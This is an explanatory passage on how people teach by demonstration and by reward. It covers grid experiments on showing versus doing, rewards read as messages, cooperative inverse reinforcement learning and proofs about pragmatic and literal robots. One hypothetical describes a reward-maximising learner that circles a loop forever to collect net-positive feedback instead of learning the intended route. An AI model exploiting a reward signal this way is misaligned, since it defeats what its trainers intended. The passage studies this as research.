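People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were demonstrating it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth between colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Both groups won about the same number of points, since extra steps over safe tiles did not reduce the score. The experiment shows that people know how to make a path informative, but not how much they would give up to do so.

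In another experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals. One goal was in the lower right corner and another was further up. Someone who wanted the upper goal could go right and then up, but would at first seem to be heading for the corner. Going up first avoided this confusion. Ho and colleagues counted how often people took the clearer route to two of the goals, with three attempts at each. People who were showing a partner where the reward was took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those who were not. Some demonstrators also swerved on the way to the corner, which the model did not predict.

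Ho and colleagues then gave the paths from the coloured grid to a standard IRL algorithm, which modelled the agent as only doing the task. It recovered the tiles' values more accurately from showing than from doing, although the article presents the improvement only as a graph. The researchers helped the algorithm by not letting it give any tile except the goal a positive value. Without that restriction, it might have given orange tiles a positive value because someone kept circling over them.

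### How observers interpret a demonstration

Ho and colleagues later showed the same paths to human observers, who judged whether each colour was safe. They told only some observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. The odds of a correct judgement were multiplied by about 1.5 when the demonstrator was trying to teach, but by only 1.14 when observers were told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80 per cent of the time, the first effect would raise accuracy to 86 per cent and the second to 82 per cent.

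Knowing that the demonstrator was trying to communicate increased observers' confidence about as much as watching someone who was showing, but it improved their accuracy less.

A second pair of experiments tested whether demonstrators rely on observers to reason about the demonstrators' intentions. Eighty people crossed a grid, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green tiles threw the player over the next tile three-quarters of the time in some rounds and a quarter of the time in others. Demonstrators had to convey to a partner which kind of round it was, and won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

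Demonstrators jumped more often than people who were only doing the task, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. Someone who tries to jump over a red tile presumably expects to clear it, so even a failed attempt is informative to an observer who thinks about what the demonstrator expected. An observer who only counted successful jumps would learn as much from a safe jump as from a risky one. The risky jumps are therefore good evidence that demonstrators plan for observers who infer intentions, and that they will risk points to help those observers.

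Among 320 observers of these jumps, showing multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.31, but knowing that a jump was a demonstration made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that this knowledge had little room to have an effect because observers chose between only two possibilities.

Young children provide clearer evidence that observers interpret actions differently when they are meant to teach. Ho and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult put a block down on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult first said "Look, watch this" to some children, and for others did it deliberately but without engaging them. The children then played with similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds the adult had addressed tried more often to pick up paperclips with these blocks. Since both groups had seen the same action, the difference must have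 come from how they interpreted it. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

People can also teach by arranging things for someone else to find. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to place identical-looking keys on trays so that a player could work out which door each key opened. Another 50 people saw the most common arrangements and judged which key fitted which door. The task involves the same recursive reasoning as teaching by demonstration, but it is not IRL because the players already knew the goal and had to infer how the room worked.

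In one room, the key was on a tray equally far from both doors. Players thought it opened the second door, because a helpful designer would have put the first door's key on a tray on the left. A literal model based only on distance gave the two doors equal probability.

The literal model of designers correlated with people's placements at only 0.316, compared with 0.954 for the pragmatic model. The two models of players were much closer, at 0.906 and 0.949. Ying and colleagues chose each model's settings to fit these same judgements, so the small difference for players is weak evidence for the pragmatic model. As in the studies of coloured tiles, the evidence that people try to be informative is stronger than the evidence that observers gain much by allowing for it.

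### Rewards as messages

People also teach by rewarding and punishing. In standard reinforcement learning, the learner treats rewards as quantities to maximise. A child who gets a sticker for using the toilet might instead take the sticker to mean that they did the right thing.

The two interpretations can lead to different behaviour. Suppose an owner wants a dog to follow a path to the house and stay out of the garden, and so praises each correct move and scolds each wrong one. If walking in a loop earns the dog four praises worth 0.5 each and two scoldings worth −0.5 each, the dog gains 1 point every time round. A dog that treated this feedback as reward, and cared enough about future rewards, would keep circling and never enter the house, while a dog that took praise to mean "correct" would learn the route.

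Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested which kind of learner people expect. Thirty-nine people saw single moves by 24 virtual dogs and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). For 36 of them, the responses to one loop of six moves added up to a positive number, and the average total was 1.20. Ninety-two per cent said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so the positive totals were not due to a belief that dogs ignore future rewards.

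Seventeen participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded a dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. This second pattern does not fit the idea that each reward marks a correct action, and a reward-maximising dog could exploit it even more easily.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog appeared to improve, then walked the loop on the last day. People had gradually reduced their rewards as the dog improved, as if weaning it off them, and the average total for the loop was lower than in the first experiment, at 0.67. But 24 people still gave the dog a positive total, which left it an incentive to circle. They had little chance to notice this because the dog walked the loop only once.

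The potential-based shaping described by Ng and colleagues would avoid this problem. If the dog gained a point for every step towards the house and lost one for every step away, the points from any loop would add up to zero. People's feedback did not cancel out in this way.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, also had people teach algorithms that responded to their feedback, and again found a strong bias towards using it as communication. They describe a learner that infers the policy π* the teacher wants:

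P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

Here fᵢ is the teacher's response to action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The learner applies a kind of inverse planning to the teacher, treating rewards and punishments as the actions to explain.

The meaning of a reward can also depend on how much the learner already knows. Ho and Griffiths describe a study in which people gave a beginner a high reward for a moderately good move but gave an expert a low or negative reward for the same move. This resembles what engineers call the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of following the current policy. The study led James MacGlashan and colleagues to design COACH, an algorithm that treats human feedback as a measure of advantage, not as a reward. An earlier approach by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treats each piece of feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the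 trainer's strategy.

### A game with a shared reward

Engineers have also redesigned IRL for people who demonstrate a task in order to teach it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues identify two problems with using ordinary IRL to teach a robot from human demonstrations. A robot that adopted a person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself in the morning instead of for the person. IRL also assumes that the person performs the task efficiently, so it doesn't account for someone who stops to explain a step or show where the spare coffee is.

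Cooperative IRL, an alternative to standard IRL, is a game for a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither is written into the rules.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

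Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. These are the rewards if the robot assumes that the human is simply making whatever they like best:

| The human makes | Reward from the human's items | The robot makes | Reward from the robot's items | Total |
|---|:-:|---|:-:|:-:|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. A human who considers what the robot will learn makes one paperclip and one staple instead, giving up 0.02 points to gain 4.1. In the best solution to this game, the human does this whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that even when a robot expects expert behaviour, behaving like an expert is not always the best way to teach it.

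Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot used maximum entropy IRL to learn which areas of a map were valuable. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstrator visited other good areas too. They tested 500 reward functions with 3 features and 500 with 10, and the robot did better after the instructive demonstrations in both cases. The instructive demonstrators were programs that knew how the robot learned, so the simulations show what good teaching could achieve but don't test how well people would teach.

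Finding the best pair of strategies for the human and the robot takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their method does not assume that the human is perfectly rational. It could solve larger games, in which the human taught, the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching, and the human got more of what they wanted.

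A harder problem is that the best strategies for the human and the robot depend on each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the human's strategy.

### When nobody is teaching

A pragmatic observer can go badly wrong if the person crossing the nine-square room is not teaching. When orange is safe, someone who is only doing the task takes the direct route 88 per cent of the time, and each time a pragmatic observer would conclude that orange was probably dangerous. A literal observer who sees a teacher take the direct route learns too little, putting the chance that orange is safe at 47 per cent when 20 per cent would be justified.

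Milli and Dragan prove that the first kind of mismatch is never better than the second, in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff U:

U(teacher, pragmatic robot) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(plain actor, literal robot) ≥ U(plain actor, pragmatic robot)

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best partner for a teacher. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a plain actor does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a plain actor. The proof does not establish how large the differences are, so a pragmatic robot could still be the better choice if nearly everyone taught in the way it expected.

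Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the human paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured grid. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is more surprising, because the pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage with teachers.

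Part of the explanation is that people teach in different ways, and some hardly teach at all. The model of showing was the better description for only 70 per cent of the people Ho and colleagues asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a similar mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real demonstrators must have differed from the model in other ways too.

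An observer might avoid the problem by allowing that the person could be either teaching or only doing the task. If the observer in the nine-square room thinks these equally likely, the direct route lowers the probability that orange is safe to 37 per cent, which is between the literal and pragmatic answers. Ho and colleagues built an observer of this kind in 2020, and it correctly assigned a higher probability of communicating to people who were showing the task than to people who were only doing it.

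Milli and Dragan tried something similar by giving the pragmatic robot a model that mixed showing and doing. The mixture predicted people's moves much better than either model alone, but the robot inferred the reward no more accurately. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even make inference worse, because a model may improve at predicting actions that already make the reward obvious while getting worse at predicting the ambiguous ones that the observer most needs to interpret. They suggest that engineers might do better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach.
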